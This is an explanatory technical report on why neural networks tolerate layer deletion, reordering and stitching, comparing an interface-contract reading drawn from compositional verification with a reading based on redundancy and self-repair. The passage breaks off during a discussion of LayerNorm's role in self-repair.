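# Whether Layer Robustness in Neural Networks Reflects Clean Interfaces or Diffuse Redundancy

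## Network layers, their boundaries and the three ways of disturbing them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of simpler functions, called layers, which run one after another. Training adjusts the weights (the numerical parameters) of all the layers together until the network as a whole does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Ordinary training places no explicit constraint on the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021).

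Researchers have removed a layer from a trained network, swapped two neighbouring layers, or joined the front of one network to the back of another, and in many cases the output changed little. The reason for this tolerance matters for verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a network has some property, and in particular for whether a proof about a large network can be built part by part.

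### Layers, activations and boundaries

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with L layers as a composition of functions:

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The output numbers are the layer's activations, and the list is its activation vector, with one entry for each neuron.

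A layer boundary is the point between two successive layers, where the activations of one become the input of the next. Cutting the network at a boundary divides it into an early part and a late part. The late part can use only the information about the original input that is present in the activations at the cut, so a boundary is a natural place to look for a specification.

The composition above fully describes a plain feed-forward stack, such as the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, where the only route from input to output runs through every layer. If someone removes the middle layer of three, the network computes f_3(f_1(x)), and f_3 receives vectors unlike any it received in training, which may not even have the right length. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had to build a VGG network with 128 channels in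 every layer so that the remaining layers would fit together after they removed some.

### Residual blocks and transformers

Most of the experiments in this area use a different design, the residual network. Its unit is the residual block, a small group of layers with a connection that carries the input around them:

x_next = x + g(x)

Here g stands for the layers inside the block. They compute an update, and the block adds the update to the vector that came in. Two blocks in a row give

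x_2 = x_0 + g_1(x_0) + g_2( x_0 + g_1(x_0) )

so the result is the original vector plus one update per block, where each update depends on the sum so far. The running vector to which the blocks add their outputs is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Information that one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it.

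The addition only makes sense if x and g(x) have the same length. Long stretches of a residual network therefore share one vector size, and an experimenter can skip or move a block without any mismatch. (Residual networks for images also contain a few downsampling blocks, which shrink the image grid. Veit and colleagues left these out when they shuffled blocks.)

The transformer, the design behind current language models, is a residual network too. It first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A series of blocks then updates these vectors, and a final step turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. There is also a normalisation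 step that rescales the numbers. Leaving normalisation aside, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, gives the block in two lines:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Substituting the first line into the second gives the form x + g(x) again, with g(x) = attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)). Some models, including the Pythia family that many researchers use for such experiments, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, which changes g but not the form x + g(x). In work on transformers, "layer" often means a whole block, and this report uses it that way when describing the deletion or swapping of transformer layers.

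The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 such blocks and the largest has 48. The residual stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it is hard to describe completely what may pass through a boundary in a language model.

### Deletion, reordering and stitching

**Deletion** means running the network with one or more blocks skipped. For a single residual block, the change is

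x_next = x, in place of x_next = x + g(x)

Deletion is also called layer dropping, zero ablation and, in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026), identity bypass. In the two-block formula, deleting the first block changes the output to x_0 + g_2(x_0). The sum loses the update g_1(x_0), and g_2 receives a different input. A small effect on the output can therefore come from a small missing update, or from later blocks that respond weakly to its absence. Tao and colleagues measure these two quantities separately, because the effect of a deletion can grow over training while the later blocks' response to a disturbance of fixed relative size shrinks.

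**Reordering** keeps every block but changes the sequence. Its simplest form is interchange, the swapping of two layers so that both still run:

f_1( f_2(x) ), in place of f_2( f_1(x) )

For residual blocks, the swapped pair gives x + g_2(x) + g_1(x + g_2(x)). Both updates are still in the sum, and only their inputs have changed. If neither update depends on what the other block added, both orders give exactly the same output, and the two blocks are said to commute. Adding 3 and adding 5 commute, for example, but adding 3 and doubling do not. Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, often far apart. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped only neighbours, which is a much gentler disturbance.

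Interchange differs from replacement, in which a copy of one layer takes the place of another. If a copy of layer 2 replaced layer 1, the block at position 1 would compute x + g_2(x), and g_1 would be absent from the network. Garcia insists on the distinction because interchange tests whether the order of two layers matters, while replacement tests whether one can substitute for the other. He also gives a rough argument, under simplifying assumptions, that interchange should do less harm. The error from replacement is about as large as a block's update. The error from interchange is about as large as the update multiplied by how steeply the neighbouring block responds to changes in its input, which is small when that response is mild. A network can therefore tolerate the interchange of two layers that do quite different things.

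**Stitching** involves two networks. The experimenter takes the early layers of network B, the late layers of network A, and a small trained map s to connect them:

stitched(x) = A_late( s( B_early(x) ) )

The weights of A and B stay frozen, and only the map s is trained. The map is needed because neurons have no natural order, so joining two networks directly would fail even if they differed only in the order of their neurons. The map also has to be weak, since a powerful enough map could learn to turn any vector into any other, and the result would then reflect the map rather than the networks. Bansal and colleagues mostly use linear maps. For image networks, the map mixes the channels at each image position separately, and for transformers, it acts on each token separately. As a check, they also stitched in the early layers of an untrained, random network and found that performance suffered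 badly, so the map alone was not enough for good results.

The score for stitching is the stitching penalty, the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of the intact network A. Loss can be any measure of error that suits the task. If the loss is the error rate on a set of test images and the penalty is 3 percentage points, replacing A's early layers with B's lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

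### Accuracy, perplexity and KL divergence

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the network's top answer is correct. It is easy to understand, but, as Klabunde and colleagues note, a single number per model hides differences in behaviour. Two classifiers can each be right 90% of the time and still disagree on a fifth of all inputs, if their mistakes never coincide. Several studies of language models therefore measure how often the disturbed network and the original give the same top prediction, whether or not it is correct.

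Perplexity looks at the probabilities that a language model assigns to a real text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

where P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Taking the N-th root removes the effect of length, and the inversion means that lower is better. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* has a small example with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, as if it were choosing among three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.89. If deleting a layer raises perplexity, the network has become worse at predicting the text.

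KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In these experiments p is usually the original network's distribution over next tokens and q is the disturbed network's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original network gives the three colours probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and after some change it gives each one third. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.46. Swapping p and q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Tao and colleagues also use a symmetric variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

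The choice of score affects what a result can mean. Accuracy and perplexity compare the disturbed network's outputs with the right answers, while KL divergence compares them with the original network's outputs. A disturbance that improved the network would still produce a positive KL divergence, and one that altered many predictions could leave accuracy unchanged if the gains and losses cancelled out.

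All of these scores are normally averages over a finite sample of inputs, and an average can be good even when some individual results are bad. In GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 blocks, Garcia found that the pair of layers that best tolerated replacement had a mean KL divergence of 0.036, but the worst prompt in the sample reached 0.25. A guarantee would require the worst case over all possible inputs, which sampling cannot compute, and Garcia states that his measurements carry no formal guarantee.

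### Two readings of the same tolerance

When a network loses a block or has two blocks swapped and its scores hardly change, one possible explanation is that its parts are interchangeable and share a common interface. One light bulb can replace another because bulbs and sockets follow a standard. Perhaps training leads a network's layers to a shared format for the vector at each boundary, so that any part that handles the format will work. Bansal and colleagues use this kind of language when they describe "plugging in" the internals of one network to another.

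But the same result could mean that no single part matters much, just as a rope still holds after one strand snaps because the other strands carry the load. Veit and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They conclude from deletion and reordering that the many paths through a residual network do not strongly depend on each other.

Researchers have not settled on one interpretation, even of a single experiment. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman et al., 2023) takes the deletion results of Veit and colleagues as strong support for adjacent layers encoding similar representations, which seems closer to a shared format. Lad and colleagues suggest that tolerance to swaps shows that some operations commute, and that the robustness of the middle layers points to redundancy or to self-repair, where later components partly make up for a missing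 earlier one. Stitching results are also open to interpretation. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski et al., 2023) starts from the view that stitching measures how far representations can be interchanged, but ends up suspecting that the trained map sometimes finds different vectors that merely lead to similar results.

Both readings can also be true of the same network. Every block in a residual network adds to the same running vector, so the blocks share some format regardless of training. This explains why a block can be moved at all, but not whether anyone could write down which properties of the vector the later blocks depend on.

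Whether robustness comes from a common interface between layers or from spare capacity is the central question for anyone who wants to prove a property of a large network by proving things about its parts. Such a proof needs a contract at each boundary, stating what the earlier part guarantees about its output and the later part may therefore assume. If the layers share a common interface, the contract could describe it, but if the network survives damage through spare capacity, there may be no short statement that is both true of the boundary and strong enough to use in the proof.

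## What makes a layer boundary an interface with a contract

### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract has two halves, an assumption about a component's input and a guarantee about its output. The guarantee has to hold only for inputs that satisfy the assumption. Verification researchers write the claim that a component M fulfils its contract as a triple:

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

If M is a layer or stack of layers that takes one vector and returns another, the triple is true when M(x) satisfies G for every x that satisfies A. Even one rare exception makes it false.

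Now let M1 be the early part of a network, M2 the late part, and I some statement about the activations at the boundary between them. The sequential rule is:

if ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨I⟩ and ⟨I⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M1 followed by M2 ⟨G⟩

The proof applies the two triples in order. If an input satisfies A, the triple for M1 guarantees that the activations at the boundary satisfy I, and the triple for M2 then guarantees that the output satisfies G. A verifier can therefore check M1 and M2 separately. With a statement at every boundary, the rule extends to any number of layers, and the verifier checks each layer only against the statements on either side of it. In a residual network, the component must be the whole block, x + g(x), not just the update g(x).

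The rule grew out of Hoare's logic for sequential programs. Lamport and Schneider, in *The "Hoare Logic" of CSP, and All That*, describe this logic as treating a program as a relation between a precondition and a postcondition, and deriving the program's properties from those of its components. Programs that run at the same time are harder to reason about because each can disturb the others. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions modelled on pre- and postconditions. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, extended specifications to programs that interfere through shared storage or messages. Pnueli (1984), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, brought the idea into temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves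 over time. Păsăreanu (2012), in *Automated Compositional Verification*, credits Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Pnueli with assume-guarantee reasoning.

*Assumption-Commitment-based Reasoning* (Hannemann and Bredereke, 2004) gives a simple example from this tradition. A program repeatedly receives two numbers and sends out their sum. Its outputs are not always even, but they are if its environment sends it only odd numbers.

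Concurrent components can depend on each other in a circle, each working correctly only as long as the other does. Păsăreanu shows that a naive rule for reasoning about such circles is unsound, meaning it can prove false statements, and that induction over time steps fixes it. The layers of a feed-forward network run in a fixed order during a single pass, so there is no circle and the sequential rule is enough. A loop appears only when the output comes back as input, as when a language model generates text token by token or a controller steers a car.

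### Substitution under a contract

Take an input x between −1 and 1, an early layer M1(x) = 2x + 1 and a late layer M2(y) = max(0, y). The early layer produces values between −1 and 3, and the late layer turns any such value into a number between 0 and 3:

⟨x in [−1, 1]⟩ 2x + 1 ⟨y in [−1, 3]⟩

⟨y in [−1, 3]⟩ max(0, y) ⟨z in [0, 3]⟩

The contract at the boundary is that y lies in [−1, 3]. If an engineer replaces M1 with x², the new layer produces values between 0 and 1. These satisfy the contract, so the output stays in [0, 3] and the engineer doesn't need to recheck M2. If the replacement is 3x + 1 instead, an input of 1 gives y = 4, which breaks the contract, and the network outputs 4, outside the range [0, 3].

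A replacement component may assume less and guarantee more than the original. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines this relation, called refinement, with sets. It first extends each guarantee to allow any behavior when the assumption fails. One contract then refines another if its assumption set contains the other's and its guarantee set lies inside the other's, so every component that implements the first contract also satisfies the second. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) puts the same relation in logical form and uses it to express substitutability. The layer x + 1, for example, accepts any x between −1.5 and 2 and returns values between −0.5 and 3, so it can replace 2x + 1 with some margin. Quite different components can therefore do the same task if they all meet its contract,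 and *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) builds this into its basic definitions.

The replacement x² in the example meets the contract but computes a different function, so for x = −1 the network now outputs 1 instead of 0. A contract protects only the property written into it, so a part that meets one need not give good scores. The replacement 2x − 2 breaks the contract by producing values between −4 and 0, yet the final output is always 0 and so still lies in [0, 3]. Good scores after a replacement therefore do not establish that the new part met a contract. Stitching also replaces part of a network, but the stitching penalty does not measure whether the new part meets any stated contract.

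### Some contract always exists

Let R be the set of all activation vectors that M1 can produce from inputs satisfying A. The triple ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨R⟩ is true by definition. If the whole network satisfies G, then ⟨R⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩ is also true, because M2 never receives anything outside R. Every true property of every network therefore has a proof by contract at any boundary, however tangled the computation is. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) make the equivalent point that their own rule is trivially complete, because a prover can always use the other component itself as the assumption.

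The mere existence of a contract thus cannot separate a clean interface from a diffuse computation. What can separate them is whether a useful contract exists, and a second set helps to make that precise. Let W be the set of all vectors for which M2 gives an acceptable output. This is the layer version of what the 2008 paper calls the weakest assumption, the most permissive condition under which a component still has the required property. A statement I then works at the boundary exactly when

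R ⊆ I ⊆ W

that is, when it covers everything the early layers can produce and nothing that the late layers would mishandle. In the example, suppose that the requirement is an output of at most 3. Then R is the range from −1 to 3, W is every number up to 3, and the short statement "y is at most 3" fits between them. In a large network both R and W may have very complicated shapes. If R lies well inside W, there is space for a simple shape between them. If R comes close to the edge of W in many places, any valid statement has to follow that edge.

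Finding a good assumption I is hard even in conventional software. It has to be more abstract than the component it stands for but still strong enough for the proof, and Păsăreanu and colleagues say such assumptions are difficult to develop by hand. In the case studies for *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions.

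The benefit of compositional verification has varied too. Păsăreanu describes a program that arbitrates between users of a Mars rover's resources, where the compositional method scaled past five users while checking the whole system at once ran out of memory. But when Cobleigh and Avrunin tried every two-way split of a set of systems, assume-guarantee reasoning handled larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only systems a few sizes larger. More recently, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) used contracts to verify, partly by hand, an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method of the same kind could handle. In all of these systems, people had designed the components and named the messages that pass between them, which gave verification a starting point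 that a trained layer doesn't provide.

### Four tests for a clean interface

What software verifiers ask of an assumption suggests a standard for layer boundaries. The list is a synthesis and not an established definition. A boundary is a clean interface if it has a contract that is

1. compact, so that its description is much shorter than that of the layers it summarises;
2. checkable, so that a person or program can establish whether it holds;
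3. strong enough for the later layers, so that the required property follows from it;
4. independent of the neighbours' weights, so that it survives retraining or replacement on either side.

Consider how these apply to the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 entries per token.

A contract that gives each entry a minimum and a maximum needs 1,536 numbers per token position, which is small by the standards of a neural network. Relating every pair of entries as well would add almost 300,000 pairs. Listing the whole reachable set R is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts. But a contract can leave out some of what crosses the boundary. In one example from the 2008 paper, two clients and a server communicate through eight kinds of action. The learning algorithm produced an assumption with eight states, although a much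 smaller one would have been enough. A contract for a residual stream might also be small if the property at stake depends on only a few directions in the stream.

It is also easy to check whether a given vector lies within a set of ranges. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix and adds constants, proving that the outputs stay within their ranges takes only simple arithmetic. To find the largest possible value of an output, take whichever end of each input's range pushes that output up. "The vector represents a polite sentence" is shorter, but nobody can prove anything about it without a formula that picks out those vectors. Even with a formula, the proof may take a lot of computation. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) point out in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that verifying even simple neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm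 is fast in every case.

Ranges are often too weak to serve as a contract. Suppose that M1 turns a number x between −1 and 1 into the pair (x, x), and M2 subtracts one entry from the other. The output is always 0. But separate ranges for the two entries also allow the pair (1, −1), for which M2 returns 2, so ranges can only prove that the output is between −2 and 2. A contract stating that the two entries are equal would prove that the output is 0. Residual blocks have the same problem, because they add an update g(x) that depends on x, and separate ranges for x and g(x) ignore any cancellation between them. If hundreds of entries are related in many such ways and later layers use those relations, the contract can only be made stronger by making it longer.

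Independence is the most demanding test, because retraining the early layers changes the set R and retraining the late layers changes W. This doesn't matter for a proof about a frozen network, and verifiers do compute ranges inside a network from its own weights. But a contract of that kind describes only one network, so it doesn't give an engineer a specification for building a new part, as a software interface does.

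Some statements about activations hold for any weights. If a layer ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, every entry in its output is at least 0. If a block begins with a standard normalisation step, that step's output vector has a length of about √768, or 27.7, before any learned rescaling. Such statements are compact, checkable and independent of the neighbouring layers, but they are far too weak for most purposes, since vectors of that length can lead to both acceptable and unacceptable outputs. The difficulty is finding one statement that passes all four tests.

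### A shared format is not a contract

The idea that layers share a common interface can mean that they share a format, which is a convention for encoding information, or that they share a behavioural contract, which is a condition that must be true. For example, two programs may agree on the format year, month, day for dates, which lets one program read what the other wrote. They may also have a contract that the delivery date is never earlier than the order date, which a program can break while writing every date in the correct format.

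In a network that processes images of traffic lights, the format might be that later layers treat the light as red when the activation vector has a large component along a certain direction. The matching contract would be that this component exceeds some threshold whenever the image shows a red light. A contract usually needs a format because it has to refer to something in the vector. But a format does not guarantee the contract, since two networks could share the format exactly and one could still fall below the threshold for a red light in fog.

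Similarity between layers can show that they share a format, but it doesn't establish a contract. Belrose and colleagues take the deletion results as support for adjacent layers encoding similar representations, which is a claim about format. A researcher may decode the vectors at layers 10 and 11 in the same way and still have no statement about them that holds for every input. Evidence that training gives the blocks a richer format than the residual design alone provides would make contracts easier to write, but someone would still have to prove them.

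### Contracts that allow failures

Perhaps it is unreasonable to ask a language model's layers for guarantees without exceptions. A weaker contract lets the guarantee fail with some small probability. Let ε_i be the probability that layer i breaks its guarantee although its input satisfied the assumption. The union bound, an elementary fact of probability, states that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

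P(some layer fails) ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_L

With 32 layers that each fail 1% of the time, the upper bound is 32%. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 27.5%. The network may still give an acceptable output after a broken contract, as it did with the replacement 2x − 2 above. For this bound to guarantee a total of at most 1%, each layer could fail at most about 0.03% of the time.

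The sum is valid only if each failure rate is measured on inputs that the previous layer actually produces. For example, suppose y ranges from −1 to 3, as before, and the next layer fails whenever y is greater than 2.96. Testing with values drawn uniformly from that range will give a failure rate of about 1%. But if the previous layer outputs 2.98 for every input, the next layer will always fail. The rates also depend on the inputs to the whole network, so a rate measured on ordinary text may not hold for prompts chosen to cause failures.

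This condition removes much of the benefit of working part by part. A rate measured on the outputs of one early layer no longer applies once an engineer replaces that layer, so the contract fails the test of independence. If the measurements come from running the complete network, the same runs also show how often the final output is wrong, so adding up 32 separate rates only gives a looser version of a number the tester already has. Probabilistic contracts are worth the effort when someone can prove a layer's rate for a whole family of input distributions, or reuse it in another network.

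### Contracts around a whole network

Some of the clearest contracts in work on neural networks are at the network's outer edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) consider an automatic braking system in which a network classifies camera images of traffic lights. Whenever the light is red, the car's speed must reach zero within 3 seconds. They divide the system into two parts, each with its own contract. The network must assign the right class to the images it receives, and the brakes and vehicle must stop the car within 3 seconds if the class they receive is "red".

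That contract needs a precise form, since no formula defines all images of red lights. The proposal is to group training inputs that lie close together and share a label, draw a region around each group, and ask a solver to prove that the network gives the same label everywhere in the region:

|x − c| < r implies label(x) = label(c)

Here c is the centre of the region and r its radius. The braking system is only an illustration, but the team had applied the region method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. One of the contracts covers all inputs within 0.28 of a certain point and guarantees the advisory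 "clear of conflict". The proofs cover only these regions, so the system needs a monitor that detects inputs outside them and switches to a safe action.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, derive the network's contract from the safety property of the surrounding system. They prove two things separately: that the network N satisfies a specification ψ, and that the system is safe with any function f that satisfies ψ. Their example is a car in a crosswind. A network reads the car's position from a sensor and adjusts its sideways velocity, and the goal is that the car never leaves the road as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The specification is a single line. If the current reading s and the previous reading s_prev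 are both within 3.25 of the centre, then

|N(s, s_prev) + 2s − s_prev| < 1.25

These numbers follow from their model of the car, in which the next position equals twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the network's adjustment, plus the shift in the wind. When the network meets its specification, the positions cancel, leaving up to 0.75 from errors in the two sensor readings (the current one counts double), less than 1.25 from the network's error and up to 1 from the wind. The car therefore ends up less than 3 units from the centre, and the next reading is within 3.25, so the assumption holds again at the next step. By induction over time steps, the guarantee holds for a drive of any length.

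The car's contract passes all four tests. It fits on one line, existing solvers can check it, the safety proof follows from it, and it holds for any controller that meets it, whatever its weights. But every term in it comes from outside the network, from the width of the road, the strength of the wind and the quality of the sensor. Daggitt and colleagues do not look for contracts between the network's layers because they assume, without testing, that its internals have no semantically meaningful decomposition. An engineer who wants to specify a middle layer's output has no such external quantities to start from. The requirement on that layer comes only from the property of the final output and from whatever the later layers do with the vector they receive.

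## What it means for computation to be redundantly spread out

Computation is diffusely redundant when several components can each supply much of the same effect, so that losing one changes the output little. A network with this kind of redundancy can keep working after losing a layer, even without clean interfaces between its layers. But people use the word "redundancy" for at least four different arrangements, and these respond differently to damage.

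### Four kinds of redundancy

The simplest form of redundancy is duplication, where two parts do the same job in the same way, like two identical pumps that can each supply a building with water alone.

Different parts can also produce the same effect. A building might get its water from either a pump or a tank on the roof. Biologists call this degeneracy (Edelman and Gally, 2001). The genetic code is a standard example, since several different three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid. Degenerate parts may overlap only under some conditions. The pump fails in a power cut, and the tank runs dry after a day, so someone who tested them on an ordinary afternoon would find that either is enough and miss the cases where only one works.

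Many small contributions can add up to one large effect. If a hundred donors each provide 1% of a charity's income and one leaves, the charity loses 1% of its income. The other donors don't make up the difference, so the loss looks harmless only because it is small.

Self-repair occurs when an experimenter removes one component of a network and a later component changes its output, partly restoring the network's original result. The network's weights are frozen during the experiment, so the later component computes the same function as before, and its output changes only because its input has changed.

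### Why single deletions can miss a backup

Suppose two parts of a network output the numbers a and b, and a later layer computes max(a, b), the larger of the two. On some input a = b = 1, so the later layer returns 1. If an experimenter deletes the first part, a becomes 0 and the result is still max(0, 1) = 1. Deleting only the second part also leaves the result at 1. Deleting both changes the result to max(0, 0) = 0. Someone who tested the parts only one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

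The result depends on how the later layer combines the two numbers:

| Later layer computes | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | Joint loss minus the sum of single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is the interaction between the two parts. In these examples, it is positive when each part can make up for the loss of the other, zero when their contributions add up, and negative when the result needs both. Deleting each part separately is not enough to measure it.

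A well-studied case in GPT-2 Small comes close to the first row. In this task, called indirect object identification, the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer, and the heads in a layer work separately from each other. Three of the 144 account for much of the copying of the right name to the output. The usual measure of performance is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.

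Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that this difference is normally 2.57 and changes by only 0.28 when the three heads are removed. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation and influence on the output as an irrelevant part, and that removing either can change nothing. The difference appears only after the main part is removed. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head with and without the main heads present, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are absent. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared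 with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network.

To test whether any equally severe damage would expose the same backups, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the real set in depth and in the damage they caused. With the 16 best matches, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

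The method requires the analyst to know which heads to remove first. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible triples, so a brute-force search for every backup would take a long time even in a very small language model.

### The paths through a residual network

The idea that residual networks are redundant goes back to Veit and colleagues, who described such a network as a collection of paths. Information can pass through each block or go around it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths. Deleting one block leaves half of these paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network such as VGG breaks its only path.

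They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, its error rate rose to 90%, which is chance for ten equally common classes. They then deleted single blocks from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. Deleting a downsampling block had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. A 200-layer residual network trained on the larger ImageNet dataset gave comparable results. Neither residual network needed a training method that prepares it for missing layers.

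Deleting more blocks raised the error gradually, as did swapping more randomly chosen pairs of blocks. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, and the number of paths had fallen from 2^54 to 2^44, about one thousandth of the original (the paper gives a factor of 10^−6, which seems to be a mistake). Veit and colleagues compare this gradual rise in error to the behaviour of an ensemble, a set of separate networks that average their predictions, where losing another network does only a little more harm.

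"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" acknowledges that residual networks are not strict ensembles. The 2^54 paths are built from the same 54 blocks, so deleting one block removes half the paths at once, whereas the members of a true ensemble can be removed one at a time. The outputs of the paths also do not simply add up, so listing the paths does not divide the network's output among them. Suppose that x_0 = 1, the first block adds 2, and the second block squares whatever it receives. The second block then adds (1 + 2)² = 9, but treating the two incoming paths separately would give 1² + 2² = 5.

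The experiments most directly suggest that each block makes a fairly small change and that later blocks depend only mildly on any one of them. That is closer to the hundred donors than to a spare pump. It also fits the damage from deleting ten blocks. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) lists an error of 6.37% for a 110-layer network of the same general design, so losing fewer than a fifth of the blocks roughly tripled the error rate.

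Veit and colleagues also suggest why the blocks might depend so little on each other. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, a signal that travels backwards through the network and weakens with every block. More than 95% of the paths in their network pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but paths longer than about 20 blocks contribute almost no gradient. Most of the training signal therefore comes from shorter paths, so training does little to make each block depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

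*Multi-Residual Networks* supports the idea that long chains are unnecessary. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% with 1.7 million parameters, the same number as a 110-layer network. An 8-layer version with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37%. These shallow networks were trained from scratch, so although they show that many parallel contributions can replace a deep stack, they don't establish that an existing deep network works that way.

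### The Hydra effect

When each layer contributes little, losing one does little harm, but researchers also found that later layers in language models changed their output after the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

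McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. This is easy to calculate because every layer's output goes into the same sum. A layer's total effect is how much that logit changes when they overwrite the layer's output and let all the later layers run. Overwriting or removing a component's output is called ablation. They used resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with the output it produced for a different prompt.

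For most layers and prompts, the total loss was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer may also upset the layers after it. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed much more after the ablation than before. Late MLP layers often push down the top token's logit in the intact model, and they pushed it down less after the ablation, which also reduced the loss.

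At the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation explained the most variance at layer 23 (92%). The repair was incomplete at every layer past layer 13. The pattern did not hold in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect on the output but do a lot of damage when ablated.

An earlier explanation for backup behaviour was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare components. But Chinchilla showed backup behaviour despite being trained without dropout, so this cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident, with a similar effect.

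### Repair after the loss of a single head

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and 1,209 factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead and used general text from the data on which the models had been trained. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens. They defined self-repair as

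self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head normally adds 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. On average it was incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism or follow simple rules.

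Part of it comes from the final normalisation step, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that is left:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

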